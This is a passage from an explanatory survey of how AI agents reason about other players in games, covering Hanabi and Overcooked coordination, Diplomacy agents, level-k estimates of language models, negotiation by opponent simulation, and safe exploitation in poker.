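| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

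(Off-belief learning is another method that trains in levels. Each agent interprets earlier moves as if a given reference player had made them.)

The method with the record cross-play score did worst with Will-Hanabi. Its agents agreed almost perfectly with each other on a way of playing that nobody else used. Cui's agents are not in this comparison, and their score of 16.59 can't be compared with these numbers because their imitation bot was different. The network in the last row combines the two strengths. It learned by self-play, with an extra incentive to choose the moves that the program, which followed the written conventions, would choose.

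The programs also had the best cross-play on Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game. On one layout, where partners must work out a convention during play, Fable's programs scored 218, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 23. Chirra and colleagues found code that models the partner, signals an intended convention and changes course if the partner doesn't follow. Some of the success may come from shared knowledge, since language models learn from much of the same text. The success can't all come from memory of the benchmark, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard layouts and still beat every earlier method in cross-play.

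Such programs can be revised over rounds of testing, which seems to matter a great deal. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that models without this chance to revise, most of them older, often failed in far simpler games.

### Diplomacy, where partners are also rivals

Hanabi players all share the same goal, but in the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack often succeeds only if a neighbour's unit supports it, so players need temporary allies among their opponents. Researchers mostly studied the version without talking, where players can signal only through their moves.

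In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. Each turn, DORA considers a set of plausible orders for every player, approximates an equilibrium over those orders, and follows its own strategy in that equilibrium. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, it beat top human players with an average score of 78 percent over 26 games.

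Results were different in the full seven-player game, where the score depends on each player's share of the centres and equal players get 14.3 percent each. One DORA agent scored 11 percent among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1 percent among six DORAs. When the researchers trained DORA a second time, one agent from either run scored only 3 to 8 percent among six from the other.

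The contrast arises because equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees each side at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, whereas a seven-player game can have many incompatible equilibria. For example, two allies may have to settle which of them attacks and which supports, and either arrangement works if both expect it. An agent that always attacks gets no help from allies that expect it to support them. DORA's problem was that it had learned an accurate model of players like itself and applied it to players who behaved differently. Depth wasn't the cause, because DORA had no fixed level of reasoning.

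One reply was to tie the agent to human habits. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the agent starts from a policy $\tau$ that imitates human players, and pays a penalty for straying from it:

$$U(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

Here $u$ is the expected score, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For fixed behaviour by the others, the best policy is

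$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

This is the quantal response formula with a precision of $1/\lambda$ and human habits as its starting point. Suppose people choose one order 10 percent of the time and an alternative 90 percent, and the rarer order would raise the final score by 10 percentage points. The agent chooses the rarer order 23 percent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and practically always with $\lambda = 0.001$.

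With $\lambda = 0.1$, Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation against six imitators. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5 percent more than the same search without a penalty and also predicted human orders better. DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1 percent of the time.

A successor, Diplodocus, also allowed for differences between people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had it assume a mixture of players, some close to human habits and some more calculating, while it played in the calculating way itself. They ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The table gives each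 agent's results over 50 games, ranked among the 43 participants who played at least five:

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger tie to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker tie | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The third agent is in effect a level 1 player whose level 0 is an imitation of real people. It did respectably. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the tournament is too small to prove that Diplodocus was better. In a separate test among AI agents, the gap was clear: Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 percent and the third agent scored 18. The imitation blunders more often than people do, so an agent trained only to exploit it learns to count on mistakes that real opponents won't make.

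These results come from an earlier period of AI research. *DipLLM* (2025) used a fine-tuned language model to play Diplomacy without negotiation, and compared it with Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) set up the full game, including negotiation, for general language models and tested 16 of them.

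## How language models judge the depth of other players

The strongest Diplomacy agents contained an explicit model of how people play. A general-purpose language model has no separate component for predicting opponents, so researchers have to infer what it expects others to do from its choices and written reasoning. Mu and colleagues avoided this by setting each agent's reasoning level in the prompt. Most studies let the model play freely and estimate its level afterwards, which is difficult.

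### From choices to a level

The usual method is to have a model play a game many times and find the mixture of levels that makes its choices most probable. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, describe a player by

$$P(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \alpha_k P_k(a),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on level $k$ and $P_k(a)$ is the chance that a level $k$ player picks action $a$. Level 0 picks at random. A higher level picks its best response to the level below with probability $1-\varepsilon_k$ and makes a mistake otherwise. A program searches for the weights and error rates that give the observed choices the highest probability.

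One of the benchmark's fifteen games is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a model defects in 24 of 30 rounds. Very different players would do this:

| Player | Chance of defecting | Mean level |
|---|---|---|
| 40% level 0, 60% level 1, no mistakes | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40% level 0, 60% level 3, no mistakes | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Always level 3, mistaken 20% of the time | 0.8 | 3.0 |

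The data can't distinguish these players because every level from 1 up defects. A cognitive hierarchy model instead sets all the level weights with one parameter, $\tau$, estimated here at about 0.9. This estimate is unique only because the model assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, since the choices alone don't determine how the weight is divided among levels 1 and above.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, use *truncated quantal response*, which adds softmax noise to the hierarchy:

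$$P_k(a) \propto e^{\gamma k\, u_k(a)}.$$

Here $u_k(a)$ is the payoff a level $k$ player expects against the mixture of lower levels. The factor $\gamma k$ makes deeper players more precise, and $\gamma$ is meant to account for how easy the game is. Jia and colleagues fit $\tau$ and $\gamma$ separately for each game. In the example above, a $\tau$ of 0.9 with a very large $\gamma$ and a $\tau$ of 3 with a $\gamma$ of 0.4 both predict 80 percent defection, so that single proportion can't determine both parameters.

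Even a perfect estimate of a player's level would not establish why the player made a particular guess. Someone who guesses 22 in the guessing contest may be unable to reason beyond two steps, or may be able to reason all the way to 0 but expect the others to average 33. A player of the second kind is right to stop at 22 against ordinary people. Similarly, a language model that guesses 0 may have worked it out or reproduced the textbook answer.

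Researchers can separate a player's ability from its beliefs about its opponent by telling it how deeply the opponent reasons, so that any remaining error comes from ability. They can also change the description of the opponent and see whether the player's choice changes. In the two-player guessing contest, 0 is the best guess whatever the player believes about the opponent, so those beliefs can't justify a higher guess.

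### Scores from matrix games

Liu and colleagues estimate depth instead of counting winnings because winnings depend on the game and the opponent. In one of their examples, a player predicts a random opponent perfectly, best-responds, and still earns 0.5 while the opponent earns 3. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which newer models have since replaced. The models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 with the level-k fit and from 0.44 to 1.25 with the cognitive hierarchy. The choice of formula mattered a good deal for some models. Llama, for example, ranked first at 1.13 with the level-k fit but third at 0.75 with the cognitive hierarchy.

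Liu and colleagues also report that a model's estimated level hardly varies with its opponent, and take this as a sign that the measure is robust. But the basic prompt contained only the rules and payoffs, with no record of earlier rounds, so a model had little basis for treating opponents differently.

Adding that record raised the estimated level of all six models, but this need not mean they reasoned more deeply. A model shown what its opponent usually does can best-respond to that directly. Letting each model discuss the game with an adviser, a second model of the same type, lowered the estimated level of five of the six. The discussion may have made them more cooperative, and this kind of fit can give cooperative play a low level even when the reasoning behind it isn't shallow.

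Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 plays of each. These are some of their estimates of $\tau$ for the basic version of each game:

| Model | Zero-sum | Cooperation | Mixed-motive | Sequential | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 3.08 |
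| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 3.59 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 1.56 | 2.83 |

GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 took first place, alone or tied, in most of the games. But DeepSeek-R1's estimates range from 0.08 to 4.23 across all the games, and Granite, a very small model, scored highest in the mixed-motive game. Granite is unlikely to reason more deeply about other players than GPT-o1 does.

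A more likely explanation is that the score mostly measures how consistently a model picks the action that the theory assigns to higher levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always defects gets a high score even if it never considers the other player, and a model that cooperates half the time looks like level 0. In a game like matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to choose at random, a model that played the equilibrium would also look like level 0. GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores in all three cooperation games, probably because both made the same choice every time.

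Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably raise their scores. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the zero-sum game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game. Scores also changed when Jia and colleagues gave the models a persona. GPT-4o, for example, scored higher with a female persona than with a male one. In the one game with a human comparison, people ranked in the middle, below 17 of the model set-ups.

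### Telling a model whom it faces

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate ability from belief much more cleanly. They tested eight models on the guessing contest, on a new six-by-six game that the models could not have memorised, and on the money request game. The money request game works much like the earlier game with ten boxes. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best response is therefore to ask for one less than the other player, unless the other player asks for 11, in which case it is to ask for 20.

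When told how deeply an opponent reasoned, most of the models could find the best response, even at quite deep levels. Many of the failures in the guessing contest came from arithmetic, and accepting answers within 10 percent of the right one instead of 5 percent often improved the results markedly. Earlier work such as *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) had looked for ways to make language models reason more deeply. By 2025 most models could already reason to a specified depth, and the more interesting question was what depth they would choose.

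The researchers then let the models choose, and varied only the description of the opponent. The table shows each model's most common level in the guessing contest:

| Model | Not specified | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
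| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| OpenAI o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek V3 | equilibrium | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

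o3 plays the equilibrium against a copy of itself, so it can reason further than the level 2 it stops at against a human. A benchmark that recorded only the first column would rank o3-mini far above o3. Some models also didn't expect perfect play from other language models, reasoning that a language model learns from human data and would therefore play about one level above people.

When the models had to write out their reasoning, most stopped at level 3 or 4. In 37 percent of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking reasoned to a higher level than it finally played. It seems to have been adjusting to its opponent, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer.

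Several models were also too predictable in the money request game. Its only equilibrium requires players to choose at random among the amounts from 15 to 20. These models picked amounts in this range, but they kept picking the same one or two, even when their output was set to be more random. An opponent who knows a model's favourite amount can request one less and collect the bonus whenever the model picks it.

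### Do language models overestimate people?

In *Strategizing with AI*, published in the Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 16 scenarios from earlier experiments with people, asking each model 50 times per scenario. HSE University's announcement of the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, reported that language models expect people to be more logical than they are, play "too smart" in the guessing contest and often lose.

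The models mostly guessed lower than the people had, which the article takes to mean that they saw their competitors as more sophisticated than the human players did. That seems right. But whether a model *over*estimates people depends on a different comparison. The winning number is a fraction of the average, so a player who predicts the crowd perfectly should guess well below the crowd. The table adds the winning number, calculated from the human average, for the four scenarios with 18 players and a published average:

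| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Students of various faculties | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
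| Game theory conference audiences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 average guesses, 11 are below the winning number and 9 above it. Llama guessed too low in all four cases, often by a lot, and Gemini did so in three, so both usually overestimated how deeply people reason. The two GPT models each guessed too high in three of the four, so they more often underestimated people. Claude was within about three points of the winning number in all but one case. The announcement's claim therefore holds for some of these models but not for language models in general. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's results also suggest this, since five of their eight models usually played level 2 against humans, which is close to what wins against a room of students.

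All these numbers are harder to interpret because the prompt described each model as a member of the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A low guess against game theorists might mean that the model expects them to reason deeply, or that it is playing the part of a game theorist.

This matters most in the two-player scenarios, where no guess does better than 0. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. In a sample answer, GPT-4o mini started from 50, moved to 33 and settled on 22, as if it were in a large group. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models fail to find the dominant strategy. Some models may have been imitating students who would also have missed it, since only 10 percent of undergraduates chose 0 in the original experiment.

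The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the target was two thirds of the average, GPT-4o guessed 8.6 against people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and 30.4 against people who do badly on it. Gemini guessed 0.4 and 24.9, respectively. Rephrasing the prompt with synonyms also raised GPT-4o mini's average in the second row of the table from 22.2 to 33.5, which would move it from level 2 to level 1.

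In the same scenario, larger Llama models guessed lower. Those with 1, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 53.0, 42.5, 34.1 and 17.7. Alekseenko and colleagues suggest that size is a good proxy for sophistication. The 405-billion model came closest to the equilibrium, but the winning number was 24.5, so its average guess was 6.8 too low, while the 70-billion model's was 9.6 too high. Better judgement doesn't simply mean lower guesses in people either, as David Gill and his co-authors found that people with good judgement are less inclined to choose 0.

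People seem to make the opposite adjustment when they face machines. In Barak and Costa-Gomes' experiment, people guessed lower against language models and chose exactly 0 more often. They expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. The winner of a contest got £3 and tied winners split it, so if all three players in a group chose 0, each got £1. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning*, found that people overestimate rivals who have an AI adviser and use higher levels of thinking against them.

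So a person may choose 0 because they expect a perfect reasoner, while the model guesses 22 because it expects an ordinary person. The person's mistake makes them lose only if the group is large enough. Against two models guessing 22, the winning number is 9.8 and the person still wins, but against 17 such models it is 13.9 and the person loses.

### Does the level change during play?

The guessing contest shows how a player starts, but over repeated rounds a player can also learn how the others behave. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, learns in this way. He tested 360 combinations of six model sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five randomness settings, two levels of numerical precision, versions with and without instruction training, and three ways of framing the game.

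The repeated game was a ten-round public goods game with four players. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so keeping everything is the dominant strategy, although the group does best if everyone gives everything. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and then give less, and their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. Models of every size gave slightly more over time on average.

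When told the others' average contribution, the largest model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, much as people do. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a contribution level that suits the type of game and keep to it, without working anything out from the current round.

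That describes the behaviour well, but there may be other explanations. The models played in groups with the same settings, so no group had a stubborn free rider to lower contributions, as can happen among people. The idea of a fixed level also fits the guessing contest rather poorly. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100 and doesn't match any level that starts from 50. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 44.5 with its parameters stored at eight bits each and about 0.9 at four bits, although a difference in rounding should not turn a shallow reasoner into a deep one.

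Teo notes that larger and newer models behave differently. In Affonso's (2026) benchmark of 25 models, models did defect in the last round of games with a known end. Teo's findings should therefore not be applied to the models that companies now deploy as agents.

### Coordinating without talking

Competitive games reward a player for staying one step ahead. When two players want the same thing, each has to work out what the other knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this with a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. (The title refers to a classic test of whether a child understands that someone else holds a false belief, which models may recognise from their training data.)

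In one scenario, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". What the players know about each other varies:

| Who knows what | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both professions | stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for anything else, so the tailor should follow |
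| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

The prompt always told both players who knew what. Fourteen models, from 1 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. When one player lacked information, most of the other models picked it in only 20 to 30 percent of games. When both players lacked information, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even with that instruction, most agreed in only 10 to 30 percent of games, about as often as two players choosing at random would. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without the instruction.

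Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning as mistakes about the professions and the words, mistakes about who knew what, or mistakes in turning correct beliefs into a choice. When only one player had information, the most common errors were misjudging or ignoring what the other player knew. When neither player had any, models most often picked the word for their own profession, as if the other player would find it equally obvious. In many failed games, the model's written reasoning was correct about what both players knew, but the model still chose badly.

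The case of the tailor and the surgeon requires only shallow level-k reasoning. If a level 0 player picks the word for its own profession, the surgeon succeeds at level 0 and the tailor needs only level 1. The failures mostly came from the informed player, so these models were missing the first step of modelling another player. A model that scores high for depth in a matrix game may still lack this simpler skill.

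The test has some weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, played them and graded the reasoning, so its own word associations may have helped it. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and sensibly choose "stitches". The test had only ten scenarios, and no people played for comparison. The results also predate the programs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra that coordinated so well in Hanabi, although those programs had been tested for hours and these models had to choose at once.

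### Simulating the opponent in a negotiation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that language models often don't correct an early misjudgment of an opponent over repeated meetings. They had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggle over the same item 20 times. The seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's limit was 63, and neither was given the other's figure. The prompts included the full record of earlier negotiations, and they tried 49 combinations of instructions, such as "cunning" against "desperate". Most of the time the model earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. No single instruction was best against all the others.

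Their remedy makes the prediction of the opponent an explicit step. Before each message, the agent does the following:

1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and takes on the opponent's role. Where it is unsure, it leans towards replies that favour the agent, which encourages the agent to try things out.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each.
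3. For each message, the agent and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

This is a version of fictitious play in which a role-playing language model replaces the count of past moves. Unlike ShapeLLM, it changes no weights. Liu and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in four roles each, two in the haggling game and two in a resource-trading game. The average reward rose in all 12 cases, and the method beat the alternatives in 11, though some of the gains were within the noise. Letting Claude and Qwen think for longer without simulating the opponent lowered the average reward in four of eight cases. Putting all the steps into one long prompt usually worked less well than separate simulations.

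The simulated opponent also became more accurate with experience. The message it ranked best increasingly matched the one that would have done best against the real opponent. When the agent and its opponent were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used a smaller model for the simulation, because a model simulating a copy of itself has an unfair advantage.

They also bound how much reward an agent can lose when its simulation of the opponent is wrong. If the predicted probabilities for the opponent's reply at turn $h$ are off by at most $\varepsilon_h$ in total variation distance, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the simulated value of any policy is off by at most $\sum_h \varepsilon_h$. The errors add up without compounding because the agent receives a reward only at the end. The bound on what the best policy against the simulation loses against the real opponent should be twice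 this sum, although Liu and colleagues give the sum itself. Suppose the opponent would accept one offer with probability 0.6 and an equally valuable one with probability 0.4, and the simulation puts both at 0.5. Each prediction is off by 0.1, but an agent that picks the second offer loses 0.2. With five opponent turns and an error of 5 percent at each, the agent could lose up to half of the possible reward.

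In the resource game, total gains were highest when both sides simulated each other, so better prediction can help both players when they can gain from trade. But the simulated opponent reflects average past behaviour, and a real opponent that knows this could mislead the simulation by playing differently in a few low-stakes rounds. The method is based on smooth fictitious play, which adds deliberate randomness to the best response to secure the long-run guarantee that Fudenberg and Levine describe. Liu and colleagues leave that randomness out because sampled text already varies. Their agents still beat three kinds of adaptive opponent, but none of those opponents tried to mislead the simulation.

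## Acting when the opponent's depth is unknown

An agent that simulates its opponent, as in those negotiations, still has to decide how much to trust the simulation. In level-k terms, the obvious rule is to estimate the opponent's level from its moves and play one level higher.

### Estimating the level

The estimate comes from Bayes' rule, as in an interactive POMDP. Take repeated chicken. Suppose level 0 swerves 95 percent of the time and level 1 goes straight 95 percent of the time. The agent starts by giving them probabilities of 40 and 60 percent, their ratio in the cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$. If the opponent swerves, the probability of level 0 rises to

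$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.38}{0.41} \approx 0.93.$$

Under the rule, the agent now treats its opponent as level 0 and goes straight. But the opponent's chance of swerving next time is only 88 percent, and going straight is the better choice only if that chance is above 90 percent. Going straight would earn −0.27 on average, while swerving would earn −0.12. After a second swerve, the probability that the opponent is level 0 rises to 99.6 percent, and going straight becomes the better choice, earning 0.41 on average.

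The rule fails here because it ignores how much a mistake reduces the agent's payoff. An agent avoids this error if it weights its payoff against each level by that level's probability, and it sometimes chooses an action that is not the best response to any single level. In the earlier game with choices A, B and C, an agent whose partner is equally likely to play A or B does best with C, even though C is not the best response to either.

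Weighing the opponent's possible levels is easy for a single decision. In a longer game, each move also affects the agent's later position and what it will observe, and planning for every possible belief soon takes too much computation.

### Choosing from a library of policies

In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues compared the obvious rule with a learned one in a pursuit game. An evader crosses a 25-by-25 grid towards a destination that the pursuers don't know. One pursuer flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other moves on the ground and sees places hidden from the air, and only it can catch the evader. The two pursuers share what they see and act as one player. They score only if they catch the evader within 100 steps.

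The level 0 evader mixes a shortest-path planner with random movement. From there the researchers trained evaders up to level 8 and pursuers from level 1 to level 9, then froze them all. In each test game the evader kept one randomly drawn level, and at every step a selector chose which of the nine pursuer policies would make the next move. There were three main selectors:

- **Offline classifier.** It estimates the evader's level and picks the pursuer one level higher. It learned from games in which neither side changed policy.
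- **On-policy classifier.** It works in the same way, but learned from games that its own choices had produced.
- **Reward-trained selector.** It learned by reinforcement learning which policy to pick, without having to name the evader's level.

The reward-trained selector's return was 11.2 percent higher than the on-policy classifier's and 19.8 percent higher than the offline classifier's. The on-policy classifier's accuracy generally rose during a game. The offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps, probably because switching between policies led to situations that were not in its training games.

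The choice of policy mattered. When a single pursuer policy played the whole game, the one trained against the evader it faced had a win rate 32 percent higher on average than the others. Yet the best selector used that policy only some of the time. Late in the game, it picked that policy about as often as a random choice among the nine policies would, or less often.

Kalanther and colleagues give two reasons the matching policy may be the wrong choice. One is the problem in the chicken example. The other is that each policy learned to play from the start of a game, so it may play badly from positions that other policies led to. To test the second reason, they let a classifier play the first part of each game, then revealed the evader's true level and switched to the matching policy. The later they switched, the worse the result, and after a long enough delay the result fell below the reward-trained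 selector's.

This test is less conclusive than it looks because a late switch leaves most of the game to the classifier, which already performed worse than the selector. Starting all nine policies from the same mid-game positions would be a cleaner comparison. The selector's late choices may also look random because several policies would do equally well by then, although their actions did differ considerably.

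Another limitation is that the selector trained against the same nine evaders it would meet in the test, at the same frequencies, and none of them changed level or tried to mislead it. It does well on average against that mix, but nothing limits its losses against other evaders.

### Hedging against a wrong model

Poker shows how large those losses can be. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007, *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*) typically watched a program play five million hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, modeled it from its action frequencies, and computed a best response to the model. They then played each response against that program and others. The table gives some of the winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

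| | Against PsOpti4 | Against PsOpti6 | Against A60 | Against A80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response to PsOpti4** | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 |
| **Response to PsOpti6** | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 |
| **Response to A60** | −442 | −499 | 2,170 | −701 |
| **Response to A80** | −312 | −281 | −557 | 1,048 |
| **Near-equilibrium program** | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 |

A60 is a very weak program, but it beat every response in the study except the one built against it. Even small errors in the opponent model reduced winnings. Two of the other programs differed only in how long their training algorithm had run. The response to the first won 75 a hand against the second, while the response to the second won 106.

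The researchers' remedy is the *restricted Nash response*. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model $\hat\sigma$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do its worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\left[\,p\,u(\pi,\hat\sigma) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)\right].$$

At $p=0$ this gives an equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ a best response to the model. Against the familiar opponent that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, the solution changes twice as $p$ grows:

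| Trust in the model | Policy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| $p$ above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model.

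The trade-off can be even better in poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) applies $p$ at each decision instead of to the whole hand. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, $p = 0.5$ against an opponent that calls too often kept 46 percent of the best response's gain with only 6 percent of its exploitability. But against an opponent close to equilibrium, almost no gain was available at low risk, and the full best response was the most exploitable policy in the comparison. So the right $p$ depends on the opponent, and the agent doesn't know which kind it faces.

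### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, let the opponent's mistakes pay for the risk. Under their rule, as Damer and Gini (2017) describe it in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, the agent starts with an equilibrium policy. It departs from it only as far as its expected gains so far can cover the possible loss. One can think of an account that starts at $k_1 = 0$ and changes by

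$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, b_t) - v,$$

where $b_t$ is the opponent's move and $v$ the value of the game. The agent may use any policy whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. The account therefore can't go below zero, and the agent's expected winnings over the whole match are at least what equilibrium play guarantees. The term $u(\pi_t,b_t)$ averages over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky draw adds nothing to the account.

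In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can never leave the equilibrium mix under this rule. The mix earns 0 against every move, so the account stays at 0 even if the opponent always plays rock. Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move, "pass", which loses 1 whatever the agent does. If the opponent passes once, the account rises to 1 and the agent can risk playing paper with certainty. If the opponent then plays scissors, the account falls back to 0 and the agent returns to the equilibrium mix.

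An older rule, Safe Policy Selection, also adds $1/n$ to the account in round $n$, whether or not the opponent has made a mistake. This lets the agent experiment even in rock-paper-scissors, with a total expected loss of at most about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds.

Such rules must start from an equilibrium policy. Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that this requirement has limited successful applications to small games, because players of large games such as no-limit Texas Hold'em can compute equilibria only for simplified versions.

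### Checking the policy before playing it

Li and Huang's own method instead gives the agent a fixed budget, such as an expected loss of 0.15 chips a hand. It works in a loop:

1. The agent plays its current policy, at first an equilibrium, and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. At set points in the match, it computes a confidence interval for each frequency. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies clearly away from the equilibrium value, and assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows.
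3. It computes restricted responses to this cautious model at several values of $p$.
4. It computes the exact exploitability of each candidate, and plays one only if the result is within budget.

A bad model can make the chosen policy unprofitable, but it can't break the limit, because step 4 doesn't use the model. Here are the results for 24 Leduc opponents over 800 hands, in chips per hand:

| Method | Average gain late in the match | Highest exploitability |
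|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p = 0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Mixing in a full best response earned slightly more, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget.

The check also protects the agent from being taught and then exploited. In one test, the opponent showed an obvious weakness and then switched to a best response against the agent. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

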